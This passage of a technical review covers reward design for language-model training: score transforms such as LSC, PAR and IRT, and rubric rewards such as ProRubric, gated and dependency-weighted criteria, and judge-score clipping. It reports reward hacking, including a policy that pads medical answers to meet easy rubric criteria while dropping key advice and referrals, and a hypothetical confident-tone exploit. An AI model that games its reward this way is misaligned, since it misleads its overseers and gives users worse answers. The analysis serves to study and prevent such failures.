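| b = 1, ρ = 0 | 68 / 50 | 48 / 65 | 51 / 54 | 68 / 52 | 57 |
| b = 2, ρ = 0 | 79 / 36 | 44 / 68 | 65 / 61 | 55 / 21 | 54 |
| b = 3, ρ = 0 | 51 / 64 | 58 / 64 | 25 / 59 | 38 / 53 | 52 |
| b = 1, ρ = 1 | 49 / 35 | 54 / 51 | 89 / 7 | 64 / 60 | 51 |
| b = 2, ρ = 1 | 64 / 55 | 50 / 65 | 77 / 51 | 63 / 9 | 54 |
| b = 3, ρ = 1 | 38 / 46 | 60 / 59 | 59 / 62 | 29 / 55 | 51 |

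In the first row, IRT only adds a constant to the raw score, so all four runs had the same target as the baseline. The run at τ = 0 was almost identical to the baseline, tying with it on at least 96% of prompts. The other three ranged from 48% to 68% on harmlessness and from 50% to 65% on helpfulness, which shows how much results vary without any substantive change. The constant may have disturbed early training, before the value function had learned it, but that would still be an artifact of the run.

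The difference between the full IRT and the steep slope alone means little given swings of that size. The 7% on helpfulness is well outside that range, but it occurs only at τ = 0. With the threshold at 5, the same curvature gave 64% and 60%. The effect of the slope is just as erratic. At τ = 0 and ρ = 0, raising b from 1 to 2 lifted the harmlessness win rate from 51% to 65%, but raising b to 3, which penalises harmful answers even more heavily, dropped the win rate to 25%. On average, no setting did better than the untransformed score.

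Maura-Rivero and colleagues picked the best of these settings and evaluated the resulting policy on fresh test prompts, where its results held up. This confirms that the policy was good, but not that training again with the same settings would produce another like it.

A further set of runs transformed helpfulness instead of harmlessness. One of them only added 3 to every helpfulness score, a constant shift that leaves the raw sum's preferences between responses unchanged. On the test prompts, it won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons and 52% of the helpfulness comparisons against the same baseline, exactly matching the chosen IRT policy. The headline result is therefore no better than a lucky run of the raw sum, and the ablation can't show which part of the curve helps without evidence that the whole curve does. The untuned baseline is a separate weakness, since a raw sum with more weight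 on harmlessness might also have beaten it.

The LSC result is less vulnerable to this kind of luck. Wang and colleagues trained 14 policies on the LSC sum at different values of λ and nine at each of three raw weightings, so one unusual run would appear as an outlier on a curve.

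## Conjunction in rubric-based rewards

Rubric-based training combines dozens of scores, compared with two in the helpfulness and harmlessness experiments. A rubric lists weighted criteria for one prompt, and a language model judges which of them a response meets. Developers use rubrics where no program can check the answer, as in medical advice or long-form writing. One training rubric, for a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, has 32 criteria. They include listing concrete urgent warning signs (weight 10), not committing to a single diagnosis (9) and describing whiplash or muscle strain as common injuries (7).

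The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

R = Σ w_i · s_i / Σ w_i

Here s_i is 1 if the response meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't. Criteria with negative weights describe behaviour to avoid. Meeting one lowers the numerator, but the denominator excludes negative weights. Developers clip the result to between 0 and 1.

A verdict of "met" has a fixed meaning, so rubrics avoid the arbitrary zero of reward-model scores. But applying a concave function to each yes-or-no verdict only shifts and rescales it. To limit how much met criteria compensate for unmet ones, a developer has to combine the verdicts differently or get graded scores from the judge. Researchers tried both approaches in 2026.

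### Higher coverage, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests the weighted sum on medical questions by training Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, with GRPO. Training runs for 300 steps, with eight sampled responses per prompt and no KL penalty. The paper then measures coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. Coverage is the score on each question's own rubric, the same kind of measure as the training reward. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that practising clinicians wrote and that were not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

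Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote 10,890 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria, one of which requires an emergency referral that isn't lost in verbose text. Judging without the rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro also preferred the untrained model in 66% of the pairs with a clear winner, and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%.

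Before training the model, the team could trace the cause by editing its answers to 300 medical questions and measuring how each edit changed the reward on a 100-point scale. The table compares the weighted sum with two ways of grouping the criteria.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
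| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

An answer that drops its key advice and names one more item scores about 6 points higher under the weighted sum. Each criterion adds a fixed amount to the reward regardless of how hard it is to meet, so a policy can raise its reward most readily by meeting the easy ones.

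### Criteria that must hold together

The team's alternative, ProRubric, changes how the criteria combine. Before training, a language model sorts each rubric into two to five groups, called dimensions, that follow the stages of the task. A dimension counts only if the response complies with all of its criteria:

d_k = Π q_i, multiplied over the criteria i in dimension k

R = Σ W_k · d_k / Σ W_k

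Here q_i is 1 if the response complies with criterion i, which for a penalty criterion means avoiding the behaviour. W_k is the sum of the absolute weights in dimension k.

This changes what the policy gains by improving on one criterion. In a weighted sum with positive weights, raising the probability p_i of meeting a criterion increases the expected reward at the constant rate w_i/Σw. Under the grouped formula, if the criteria hold independently, the rate is

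(W_k / ΣW) · Π p_j, multiplied over the other criteria j in the same dimension

In a dimension with eight equally weighted criteria, suppose the policy meets each of the first seven 90% of the time. The product of those seven rates is 0.48, and the eighth criterion counts 3.8 times as much under conjunction as it would in a sum. If the policy meets each of the seven half the time, the product is 0.008, and the eighth counts a sixteenth as much as it would in a sum. The eighth criterion counts equally under both rules when the policy meets each of the other seven about 74% of the time.

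Grouping can't penalise faults that no criterion covers, so ProRubric adds a failure clause to each dimension. If an answer meets the clause's condition, such as delaying urgent care, it gets no credit for that dimension. An answer can offset an ordinary deduction by adding material, but it can't offset a failure this way.

For the car accident, the 32 criteria form four dimensions: emergency recognition (weight 59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). The emergency dimension fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. Grouping prevents compensation within a dimension, but the reward still adds the dimensions together, so one can compensate for another. An answer that passes everything except emergency recognition earns 75% of the reward. One that only explains the possible causes earns 51%, twice as much as one that only sends the user to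 hospital.

The formula is also an idealisation. The judge reads a rewritten description of each dimension, including the failure clause, and returns a single verdict rather than multiplying separate ones. The team therefore also tested the original criteria, word for word, in the same groups with an instruction that all of them must hold. The table gives each trained policy's mean over three training runs.

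| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
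| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single dimension | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and every grouped run beat every weighted-sum run. Shortening answers or changing the weights recovered almost none of it, so length alone doesn't explain the loss.

The evidence for a strict AND is weaker. Asking the judge to read the whole checklist and give one score from 1 to 10 recovered nearly 40%, as much as ProRubric, even though that score isn't a conjunction. Partial credit for each dimension also did about as well as all-or-nothing credit. The team doesn't claim that hard conjunction is the better rule. None of the successful variants scores each criterion separately and adds up the results.

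ProRubric's 36.8 is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The team attributes the remaining loss to the sum across dimensions, which still rewards added material, and ProRubric's answers average 9,800 characters. They also note that the untrained model's answers are cautious and fail most of the rubric requirements. When the judges compared answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually preferred ProRubric's and GPT-5.6-luna usually preferred the untrained model's.

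Part of the gap between the rewards also comes from training without a KL penalty. With a KL coefficient of 0.04, both rewards reached a coverage of 28.4, and appropriateness was 53.6 for ProRubric and 49.3 for the weighted sum. This 4.3-point difference fell short of the 5-point threshold the team had set in advance. The difference was much larger at 0.01, where ProRubric scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, while the weighted sum scored only 27.9 and 27.7. Grouping therefore helps most with a moderate KL penalty, and the comparison without a penalty overstates its advantage over a weighted sum trained with an adequate one.

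A simpler method, supervised fine-tuning, did better on appropriateness and coverage combined. Trained on a public set of answers, each the best of six by rubric score, the model reached an appropriateness of 66.3 and matched ProRubric's coverage. However, it lost 5.7 points on medical exam questions, while ProRubric lost almost nothing. A rubric may be good enough for choosing among a few answers but a poor target for long optimisation.

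The collapse also varies by subject. On a more general measure of appropriateness, the weighted sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered little of the loss, and only ProRubric's rewritten dimensions made a substantial difference. On research questions that call for an exhaustive list, ProRubric did slightly worse than the weighted sum.

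### The cost of a strict AND

A strict AND produces many ties. When the team merged all the criteria into one dimension, all eight responses received the same reward in about two thirds of the groups. GRPO learns only from reward differences within a group, so the policy learned nothing from those groups. If every response had the same chance of passing, a pass rate of about 5% would produce that many ties, because all eight would fail 66% of the time.

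A conjunctive reward gives the weakest signal when the policy has the most to learn. Suppose a response meets each of eight criteria independently half the time. It meets all eight once in 256 attempts on average, so only 3% of groups contain a success. In the other 97%, a response that meets seven criteria gets the same reward as one that meets none. This may explain why deleting the key advice lowered the score so little in the editing test, even with the criteria grouped. If the untrained answer already failed that dimension, the deletion could not lower its score there.

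A gate is a more selective AND that covers only the essential criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) marks each criterion as essential or additional and starts from a weighted sum. It sets the whole reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them, so the additional criteria affect the score only when a response passes the gate. For the car-accident question, a gate on the emergency referral would remove the 75% reward that ProRubric leaves.

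Yu and colleagues first stretch the scores on each criterion to spread out the responses in a group. Suppose three responses score 0.91, 0.98 and 0.99 on each of two essential criteria, all above the pass threshold. Stretching turns these scores into 0.50, 0.94 and 1.00. The middle response now counts as only partly meeting two essential criteria, so it gets no reward, although its original scores were nearly the same as the top response's. This can only happen with graded checks, such as text similarity.

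For a vision-language model trained on three datasets, the method's average score over 15 benchmarks was 1.3, 1.7 and 0.8 points higher than with rewards that check only the final result. The two methods differ in much more than the gate, such as the use of intermediate criteria and how the judge extracts answers for exact checking, so these gains don't show what the gate contributes.

### Modelling which criteria depend on others

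Some criteria make sense only if others hold. Credit for using evidence well should depend on whether the facts are right, and a penalty for omitting a medical disclaimer should apply only if the response gives medical advice. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, have a language model draw these dependencies as a graph before training. During training, they discount each criterion's score p_i when the criteria it depends on look doubtful:

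q_i = p_i · Π (q_j + (1 − q_j) · h_ij), multiplied over the criteria j on which i depends

The retention factor h_ij is the share of criterion i's credit that remains if criterion j fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition that decides whether criterion i applies at all. The reward is the weighted sum of the q_i.

Suppose the judge gives a response 0.9 for using evidence but only 0.1 for factual accuracy, a strong prerequisite with h_ij = 0.2. The adjusted evidence score is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25. A plain sum would count the full 0.9, and a hard gate would count 0. Setting every h_ij to 1 reduces the formula to the plain sum, and setting every h_ij to 0 with yes-or-no verdicts on the prerequisites reduces it to the hard gate.

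Lv and colleagues trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with GRPO and averaged the results over medical, writing and legal benchmarks.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gate | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Soft discount | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The hard gate did worse than the plain sum, although it used the same graph as the soft discount. A randomly rewired graph also did not beat the sum on the medical benchmark, so discounting criteria at random isn't enough. Judge error is one likely reason for the gate's poor result, because a single wrong "no" on a prerequisite removes the credit for everything that depends on it, and the training judge was a fairly small model. ProRubric's judge assesses a whole group at once, which may explain why grouping helped there.

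These benchmarks mostly measure rubric scores, and such scores rose in the ProRubric experiments while appropriateness fell. Lv and colleagues also ran a blind human comparison of 250 pairs of answers, in which people preferred the soft discount to the plain sum in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties. This is better evidence, but the researchers acknowledge that the comparison measures how well the answers seem to fit the rubric and doesn't replace an expert's check of the facts.

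### Graded scores from the judge

Using the judge's confidence can also reduce ties. A developer can ask the judge whether a response meets a criterion and compute D, the log-probability of "Yes" minus the log-probability of "No". Its sigmoid σ(D) is the judge's probability of "Yes". *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of adding up these scores, using Mistral-7B and Qwen3.6-27B as judges.

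Raw scores vary in scale across criteria. A judge may separate good and bad responses by 30 points on one criterion and by 5 on another, so the first dominates the sum even when both have the same weight. Fan and colleagues tried to fix this by using the correct labels to rescale every criterion to the same gap, but ranking accuracy fell, partly because dividing by a small gap magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores.

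The sigmoid fails for a different reason. On one dataset, Mistral-7B scored satisfied criteria an average of 22 points higher than unsatisfied ones, which would mean that meeting a criterion multiplies the odds of "Yes" by about three billion. Scores on that scale lie almost entirely on the flat parts of the curve. Across the four combinations of judge and dataset, 57% to 94% of the sigmoid values were above 0.98 or below 0.02, so their sum is little more than a count of "Yes" verdicts. The sigmoid's midpoint is also fixed at zero, so if a judge gives mostly negative scores, nearly all of them map to values close to 0.

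Their method, Dual-Center Clipping, takes its limits from the scores themselves:

1. Pool the scores of all the responses to a prompt on all the criteria, and sort them.
2. Split the list into a low cluster and a high cluster, choosing the split that minimises the total distance of the scores from their cluster's median.
3. Raise every score below the low median to that median, and lower every score above the high median to that one.
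4. Average the clipped scores for each response.

Suppose one response scores 30, −6, −7 and −8 on four criteria, and another scores 5, 6, 9 and −12. The first meets one criterion and the second meets three, but the raw totals are 9 and 8, so the worse response ranks higher. The medians of the negative and positive scores are −7.5 and 7.5. Clipping the scores to this range changes the totals to −13 and 11, so the better response ranks higher. The sigmoid would also rank this pair correctly, but it nearly erases the difference between a near miss and a clearer failure. It turns scores of −4 and −7 into 0.018 and 0.001, whereas clipping keeps them 3 points apart.

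Fan and colleagues ranked responses by how many criteria they truly met. The table gives the percentage of groups that each method put entirely in the right order. PointRubric has labels for every criterion, and RubricHub-6 has six responses per prompt and model-generated labels.

| Method | Mistral-7B, PointRubric | Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
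| Raw score | 75.3 | 14.9 | 84.9 | 37.0 |
| Yes or no | 31.4 | 2.3 | 62.8 | 17.2 |
| Sigmoid | 74.6 | 13.5 | 85.1 | 36.1 |
| Clipping at two centres | 77.2 | 16.1 | 85.4 | 42.1 |
| Clipping from above only | 77.5 | 16.1 | 86.6 | 40.5 |

Yes-or-no verdicts did worst by far, mainly because of ties. Clipping beat the raw score in all four columns, though by only half a point in one of them. On a separate test set with Qwen3.6-27B as judge and equal weights, the raw score and the sigmoid both did slightly better than clipping.

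The difference was larger in training. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing prompts and scored it on a writing benchmark. The untrained model scored 43.3, and training raised this to 45.8 with raw scores, 48.5 with the sigmoid and 52.2 with clipping, averaged over three runs. These runs don't show whether clipping would prevent the medical collapse, because the weighted sum did no harm on writing in the ProRubric experiments.

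### Between a plain sum and an AND

With graded scores, a developer can apply the log-sigmoid to a rubric by summing log p_i, where p_i is the judge's probability that the response meets criterion i. This reward has the same form as Wang and colleagues' reward for helpfulness and harmlessness, and it creates different incentives from the plain sum or product of the p_i. The table shows how much the reward rises when p_i increases by 10 percentage points for one of eight criteria. The units differ between columns, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

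| Improvement | Other seven criteria | Average of p | Product of p | Sum of log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 95% each | 0.013 | 0.070 | 0.69 |
| 10% to 20% | 50% each | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.69 |
| 90% to 100% | 95% each | 0.013 | 0.070 | 0.11 |

The average gives the same credit for all three improvements. With the product, the credit for improving one criterion depends on the others, so there is almost no signal while several of them are failing. With the sum of logs, the credit depends on the criterion's own level and is greatest for repairing the weakest criterion, whether or not the others are met. This avoids the product's sparse signal but gives no extra credit for satisfying every criterion in a group.

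The log-sigmoid has no lower bound, which is a serious weakness when judges are overconfident. One mistaken score of −20 subtracts 20 points, while raising a criterion from a 50% probability to certainty adds only 0.69. With a hard AND, the same mistake lowers the reward by at most the weight of one dimension.

Fan and colleagues didn't test the log-sigmoid, but two of their variants approximate it. When scores run into the tens, the log-sigmoid is almost the same as a cap at zero. With Qwen3.6-27B, capping scores at zero ordered 85.6% and 39.7% of groups correctly, better than the raw score. With Mistral-7B, it ordered only 32.4% and 6.2% correctly, against 75.3% and 14.9% for the raw score, because most of Mistral's useful distinctions lie above zero, where the cap erases them. Clipping only from above, at the high cluster's median, is equivalent to a log-sigmoid with a reference score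 for each group, and it worked with both judges. It ordered 1,004 of all 1,964 groups correctly, against 1,007 for clipping at both ends. However, the correct order was defined by the number of criteria met, so these results can show whether a concave curve resists extreme scores, but not whether it stops easy criteria from making up for a critical one.

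## What a choice of curvature assumes

Choosing a curve means deciding how much one more point of score is worth at every level. Fan and colleagues' cap at zero helped with one judge but ruined the ranking with the other, because that judge's useful distinctions lay above zero. Applying a curve to reward-model scores carries the same risk. Whether a curve suits them depends on what a point means, how stable the scale is, where the errors lie, how much the best answers matter, and whose preferences the scores represent.

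### What a point of score means

One reasonable argument for reading a gap between two Bradley–Terry scores as a difference in quality is that raters make fewer mistakes when one response is much better. If their errors in judging quality were equally large on every pair, the gap would be proportional to the difference in quality.

Mistakes vary in size from pair to pair because some differences are easier to see than others. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares fixing an obvious spelling error to replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate information, two improvements that raters would notice almost every time. If raters pick the better answer 99% of the time in both cases, both pairs get a gap of 4.6. But if a wrong drug dose looks plausible and only 60% of raters pick the answer with the correct dose, the gap is 0.4, so the spelling fix counts 11 times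 as much as the correct dose.

No function of the centred score can fix this. Suppose the worse answer in each 99% pair is the reference for its prompt. Both better answers then have a centred score of 4.6, so any such function gives them the same reward.

Whitfill and Slocum prove a more general version. Suppose two models differ on only two prompts, and each is better on one of them. Two developers can agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparison data are identical, so an algorithm that learns only from comparisons gives both developers the same model, which is wrong for one of them. The proof assumes that a given comparison always has the same result. Real raters are inconsistent, and the Bradley–Terry model uses that inconsistency to estimate preference strength, so the case against Bradley–Terry rests more on the spelling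 example than on the theorem.

They also show that if a developer's preferences among models satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, there is a reward function whose average, summed over prompts, ranks the models correctly. This function is unique except for a positive factor shared by all prompts and a constant for each prompt. Changing λ can absorb the factor, and the constants cancel. So at most one curve can be right, and choosing LSC amounts to asserting that it is log σ(z).

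### Strength of preference and attitude to risk

Decision theorists distinguish between how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another and which gambles that person would accept. A measurable value function v describes strength of preference. If v(a) − v(b) is larger than v(c) − v(d), the step from b to a is a bigger improvement than the step from d to c. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function u describes choices under risk, and the person takes the gamble with the higher average u.

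Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, illustrate v with a doctor choosing where to work. She gives San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0, so moving from Boston to San Francisco is a bigger improvement for her than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago. Taking square roots keeps the cities in the same order but makes the first move worth 2.3 and the second 3.9. Only multiplying by a positive number or adding a constant preserves all such comparisons, so every curved transform changes some of them.

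Concavity in u can come from either source. Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, describe someone who is indifferent between three oranges for certain and an even chance of eight or none. The Arrow–Pratt measure classifies this person as risk-averse. But if going from no oranges to three is as great an improvement as going from three to eight, the person simply values extra oranges less, and the gamble itself has no effect. Their formula separates the two sources:

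−u″/u′ = −v″/v′ + v′ · k

The first term on the right measures how quickly the value of extra units declines. The number k measures aversion to risk when outcomes are expressed in units of value. Dyer and Sarin call it relative risk aversion, but it differs from the quantity of that name in the CRRA function.

For example, suppose that a developer's strength of preference is log σ(z), so −v″/v′ is σ(z) and v′ is 1 − σ(z). LSC is then the right curve if k is zero. With k = 1, the two terms add up to 1 at every score, and the right curve is −e^(−z). At z = −4 this gives −55, whereas LSC gives −4. If the developer argues for LSC both because extra quality matters less and because bad surprises are harmful, LSC's curvature accounts for only the first reason.

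Theorists disagree about whether k should be zero. Dyer and Sarin report that John Harsanyi thought a person's choices among lotteries should depend only on strength of preference, while Daniel Ellsberg and Peter Fishburn disagreed. *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice* derives a condition for reading u as strength of preference, which is that the person's comparisons of improvements in one state of the world must not depend on what would happen in the other states. *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference*, a field study that questioned 253 farmers about price risk in two consecutive years, found that risk attitude and strength of preference are distinct.

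### Measuring the curve

Dyer and Sarin list three ways to measure strength of preference: choices between lotteries, willingness to pay, and asking people directly. Lottery choices reveal v only if k is zero. Willingness to pay works only if the value of an improvement doesn't depend on how much money the person has left. Direct questions don't correspond to any observable choice. Smith and Dyer quote the economist Mark Machina, who said that, if asked to compare two improvements in this way, he would "respond to this question by asking what it meant".

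Training maximises an average, so a reward needs u, and lottery choices are the most direct test of u. Keeney and Raiffa, whom Dyer and Sarin cite on this point, expected people to think about outcomes rather than abstract amounts of value, so the lottery should use actual responses. A developer could find responses with centred scores of −2 and 2 and ask which response, if received for certain, is as good as an even chance of either. LSC implies a response scoring about −0.74, while the raw score implies one scoring 0.

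Whitfill and Slocum used willingness to pay to measure how much better one response was than another, assuming that utility is linear in money. Five labelers stated a price for the improvement in each of more than 25,000 pairs of responses, which took them roughly 6–10% longer than picking a winner. For example, the price was 6.34 for replacing the error message "#NAME?" with a full answer about data structures, and 0.13 for a slightly more formal definition of the nuclear family.

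They compared two ways of learning from these labels: DPO, which uses only the winner of each pair, and a variant that fits the prices by least squares. On held-out pairs, the variant's reward gaps had a 56% smaller squared error against the prices than DPO's. Part of that difference may come from units, since DPO's gaps are in log-odds and the prices are in money. In a second test, which avoids this problem, labelers compared pairs of simplified models that differed on only three prompts. The variant favoured the model they preferred in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for DPO.

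They also argue that the prices contradict the Bradley–Terry model because their distribution has a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve. This argument is weak because the model assumes logistic noise in the judgement of any one pair and makes no assumption about how quality gaps vary across pairs.

Prices like these could test a transform directly. A developer would score each pair with a reward model, sort the pairs by level, and compare the price of a one-point improvement at each level. The table shows the prices each transform implies, relative to the price of a one-point improvement across the reference. IRT uses b = 2 and ρ = 1, with τ at the reference.

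| Transform | From −3 to −2 | From −0.5 to 0.5 | From 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LSC | 1.84 | 1 | 0.16 |
| PAR | 0.29 | 1 | 0.29 |
| IRT | 1.42 | 1 | 0.20 |

The predictions differ enough that a modest dataset could distinguish them. For instance, if prices per point were constant above the reference, none of the three curves would fit.

A developer may need to transform curves measured for separate rewards before adding them. Smith and Dyer give the example of a person who values a life at q · √l · u(c), where q is quality of life, l is years lived and c is yearly consumption. Asked which quality is halfway in value between 0.2 and 1, this person naturally says 0.6. But to rank lives by adding separate terms, an analyst needs the logarithm of q, whose halfway point is about 0.45. Adding the curves that the natural answers suggest can rank the options wrongly.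 The same applies to rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. If a developer thinks the two multiply, as in a logical AND, valuations of helpfulness alone give its factor in the product, and the developer has to take the logarithm of that factor before adding.

### Whether the scale stays put

LSC, PAR and IRT all bend at fixed distances from the reference, so they assume that a point of score means the same thing in every reward model. The argument for this assumption is that a point is the same unit of log-odds in any calibrated model.

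Suppose a second reward model ranks every response identically but gives scores twice as large. When training on the raw score, doubling λ offsets this change exactly. With LSC, the transformed score becomes log σ(2z). One unit above the reference on the original scale, its slope is 24% of its slope at the reference, compared with 54% for log σ(z). Doubling λ restores the original incentives far below the reference but not above it, so no choice of λ recovers the original policy.

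Several ordinary things move the scale:

- **Rater noise.** Suppose raters answer at random 20% of the time. A preference of 99% then appears as 89%, and the gap shrinks from 4.6 to 2.1. A gap of 1 shrinks only to 0.8. No direct comparison can produce a gap above 2.2, so careless raters compress the large gaps before any transform does.
- **Training length.** Most preference datasets contain a single comparison for each pair, as Whitfill and Slocum point out. Once the network ranks a training pair correctly, it can still lower its loss by widening the gap, so longer training tends to inflate the scores.
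- **Regularisation.** A penalty on large scores pulls them back together. Fu and colleagues trained one reward model with an added squared penalty. PPO on its scores still collapsed, with a win rate of 0%, so a regularised scale isn't automatically a safe one.

A developer can easily check the scale of the scores on held-out comparisons by fitting a single number a so that σ(a · gap) best predicts the raters' choices. If a is 1, the scale is right. If a is 0.5, the scores are twice as large as they should be, and the curve should apply to half the centred score. If the best a differs between small and large gaps, the scale has the wrong shape and one multiplier won't fix it.

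This calibrates the model only to its raters. Careful raters and hurried ones can produce different scales for the same responses, both correctly calibrated. The hurried raters' probabilities are closer to 50%, so under LSC's definition of a good response, the policy stops gaining later.

### Flaws that pay off below the reference

Flattening the top of the scale helps most if the reward model makes its mistakes there. Overoptimization makes this plausible, as does the finding that high estimated win probabilities stop tracking the judge's verdicts. Fu and colleagues also found low scores relatively safe to optimise, which is one reason they wanted a reward that rises quickly at first. But their policies' scores started at the level of the reference responses and rose from there, so their observations at low scores came mostly from early training, when the policy still wrote ordinary answers.

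Some reward-model flaws raise the scores of bad answers. Suppose a reward model overrates confidence, so that rewriting a wrong answer in a confident tone raises its centred score from −4 to −1. Suppose a real improvement to a good answer raises its score from 1 to 4. Both changes add 3 to the raw score. Under LSC, the confident tone adds 2.70 and the real improvement adds 0.30. Under IRT, they add 6 and 0.92. Under PAR, each adds 0.25.

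Retuning λ makes this worse. Wang and colleagues needed a smaller λ with LSC to reach the same KL divergence, and in the exponential solution, the incentive is the gain in reward divided by λ. The incentive for the confident tone is 3/0.1 = 30 with the raw score at λ = 0.1, and 2.70/0.05 = 54 with LSC at λ = 0.05. A developer who made this switch to prevent reward hacking would nearly double the incentive for this hack.

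A curve can also flatten too late. With Fu and colleagues' shifted curve, σ(3(z − 3)), win rates were lower early in training and reward hacking appeared later. Over 99% of the curve's rise occurs above z = 1.4, the point where the estimated win probability passes 0.8, so the policy earns reward mainly by entering the range where the scores can't be trusted.

A developer can measure how the reward model's error varies with score before choosing where to bend the curve. The developer samples responses from a policy partway through training and groups them by centred score, including groups well below the reference. Independent judges then compare each response with the reference, and the developer plots each group's win rate against σ(z). About 400 judgements per group are enough to estimate the win rate to within 5 percentage points. If the largest errors are below the reference, a concave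 curve is unsuitable, and the developer should repair the reward model instead.

### When the best answers matter most

Wang and colleagues illustrate diminishing returns with three responses whose Bradley–Terry scores are equally spaced, where the second is much better than the first but the third is barely better than the second. Their harmlessness task is well suited to this assumption, because rewarding a policy for ever more harmless refusals would only make its responses stranger.

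A concave transformation assumes that gains matter less as the score rises, which doesn't fit proofs. Suppose the base policy proves a theorem once in 20 attempts. LSC's reference, the 85th percentile of the base policy's answers, is then probably a failed proof. If a tidier failed proof has a centred score of 2 and a correct proof has a score of 5, tidying the failed proof increases the reward under LSC by 0.57, and replacing it with a correct proof adds another 0.12. The policy gains almost five times as much from presentation as from correctness because the curve flattens before the answers become correct. With the raw score, the gains would be 2 and 3.

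The assumption also fits fiction and research ideas poorly, for a different reason. An editor who commissions ten stories and prints one cares about the best of them, and a single research idea may be worth more than the hundred before it. Balashankar and colleagues' analysis of best-of-N sampling leads to convex functions for the same reason. In such tasks even the raw score may reward excellence too little, and LSC rewards it even less.

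The midvalue method, which Smith and Dyer describe, can test this one task at a time. An expert picks the response halfway in quality from several that lie between the reference and the best available. If the best response has a centred score of 5, the halfway response should score 0.87 under LSC, 1.08 under PAR, 1.45 under IRT and 2.5 under the raw score. If it scores above 2.5, the curve should be convex. For a task where only a correct answer has any value, the expert may find that nothing lies halfway, and then no smooth curve describes the task well.

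The published runs provide little evidence on this. The LSC and IRT results come from tests on helpfulness and harmlessness data. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated PAR only on dialogue preferences and leave reasoning tasks to future work.

### One curve for every rater and prompt

A reward model usually learns from many raters and outputs a single score. Pooling the raters' choices is harmless if they have the same preferences and differ only by random error, but if their preferences differ, the single score hides the disagreement.

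Suppose every rater prefers response A to the reference 70% of the time. Three quarters of raters prefer response B to the reference 90% of the time, and the other quarter prefer it only 10% of the time, which also averages 70%. With preferences pooled, both responses get a centred score of 0.85 and an LSC reward of −0.36. Applying LSC to each group's own score and then averaging would leave A at −0.36 but lower B to −0.65. A developer who chose a concave curve to avoid bad outcomes would want that difference, since B is a bad outcome for a quarter of the raters, but a curve applied to the pooled score can't produce it.

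Mixing the groups also pulls scores towards the middle. If B improves by three points for every rater, its win probability rises to 99.5% in the majority and 69% in the minority, but the pooled score rises by only 1.6 points. LSC's slope at the pooled score is then 0.08, which is too steep for the majority (0.01 at its own score) and too shallow for the minority (0.31).

Raters also agree more on some prompts than on others. Suppose two revisions are equally valuable, but one wins 95% of comparisons with the reference on a factual question and the other wins 65% on a poem, where tastes vary. LSC's slope is then 0.05 on the factual question and 0.35 on the poem, so the policy has little left to gain on the first and much more on the second, although both answers improved by the same amount. Using a separate reference for each prompt moves the point where the curve bends but does not adjust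 for how consistently raters judge that kind of prompt.

Repeated judgements can separate disagreement between raters from noise. The developer shows the same pair to the same rater twice, some weeks apart, and to different raters once each. For response A, two verdicts match 58% of the time whether they come from one person or two. For response B, they match 82% of the time when they come from one person and 58% when they come from two. A large gap between the one-person and two-person rates is a sign that the raters form distinct groups and that the developer should fit scores for each, though some of the gap may only reflect raters remembering their earlier choice.

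A developer who fits separate scores must still decide how to weigh one group against another. Whitfill and Slocum avoid this question by treating the target as the developer's own preference. They also divide each labeler's prices by that labeler's standard deviation, which corrects for people who name high prices for everything but not for people who want opposite things. Dyer and Sarin (1979) had earlier addressed the problem directly with a theory of group decisions based on strength of preference, in which each person ranks the differences between alternatives as well as the alternatives themselves.

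### If it works in practice

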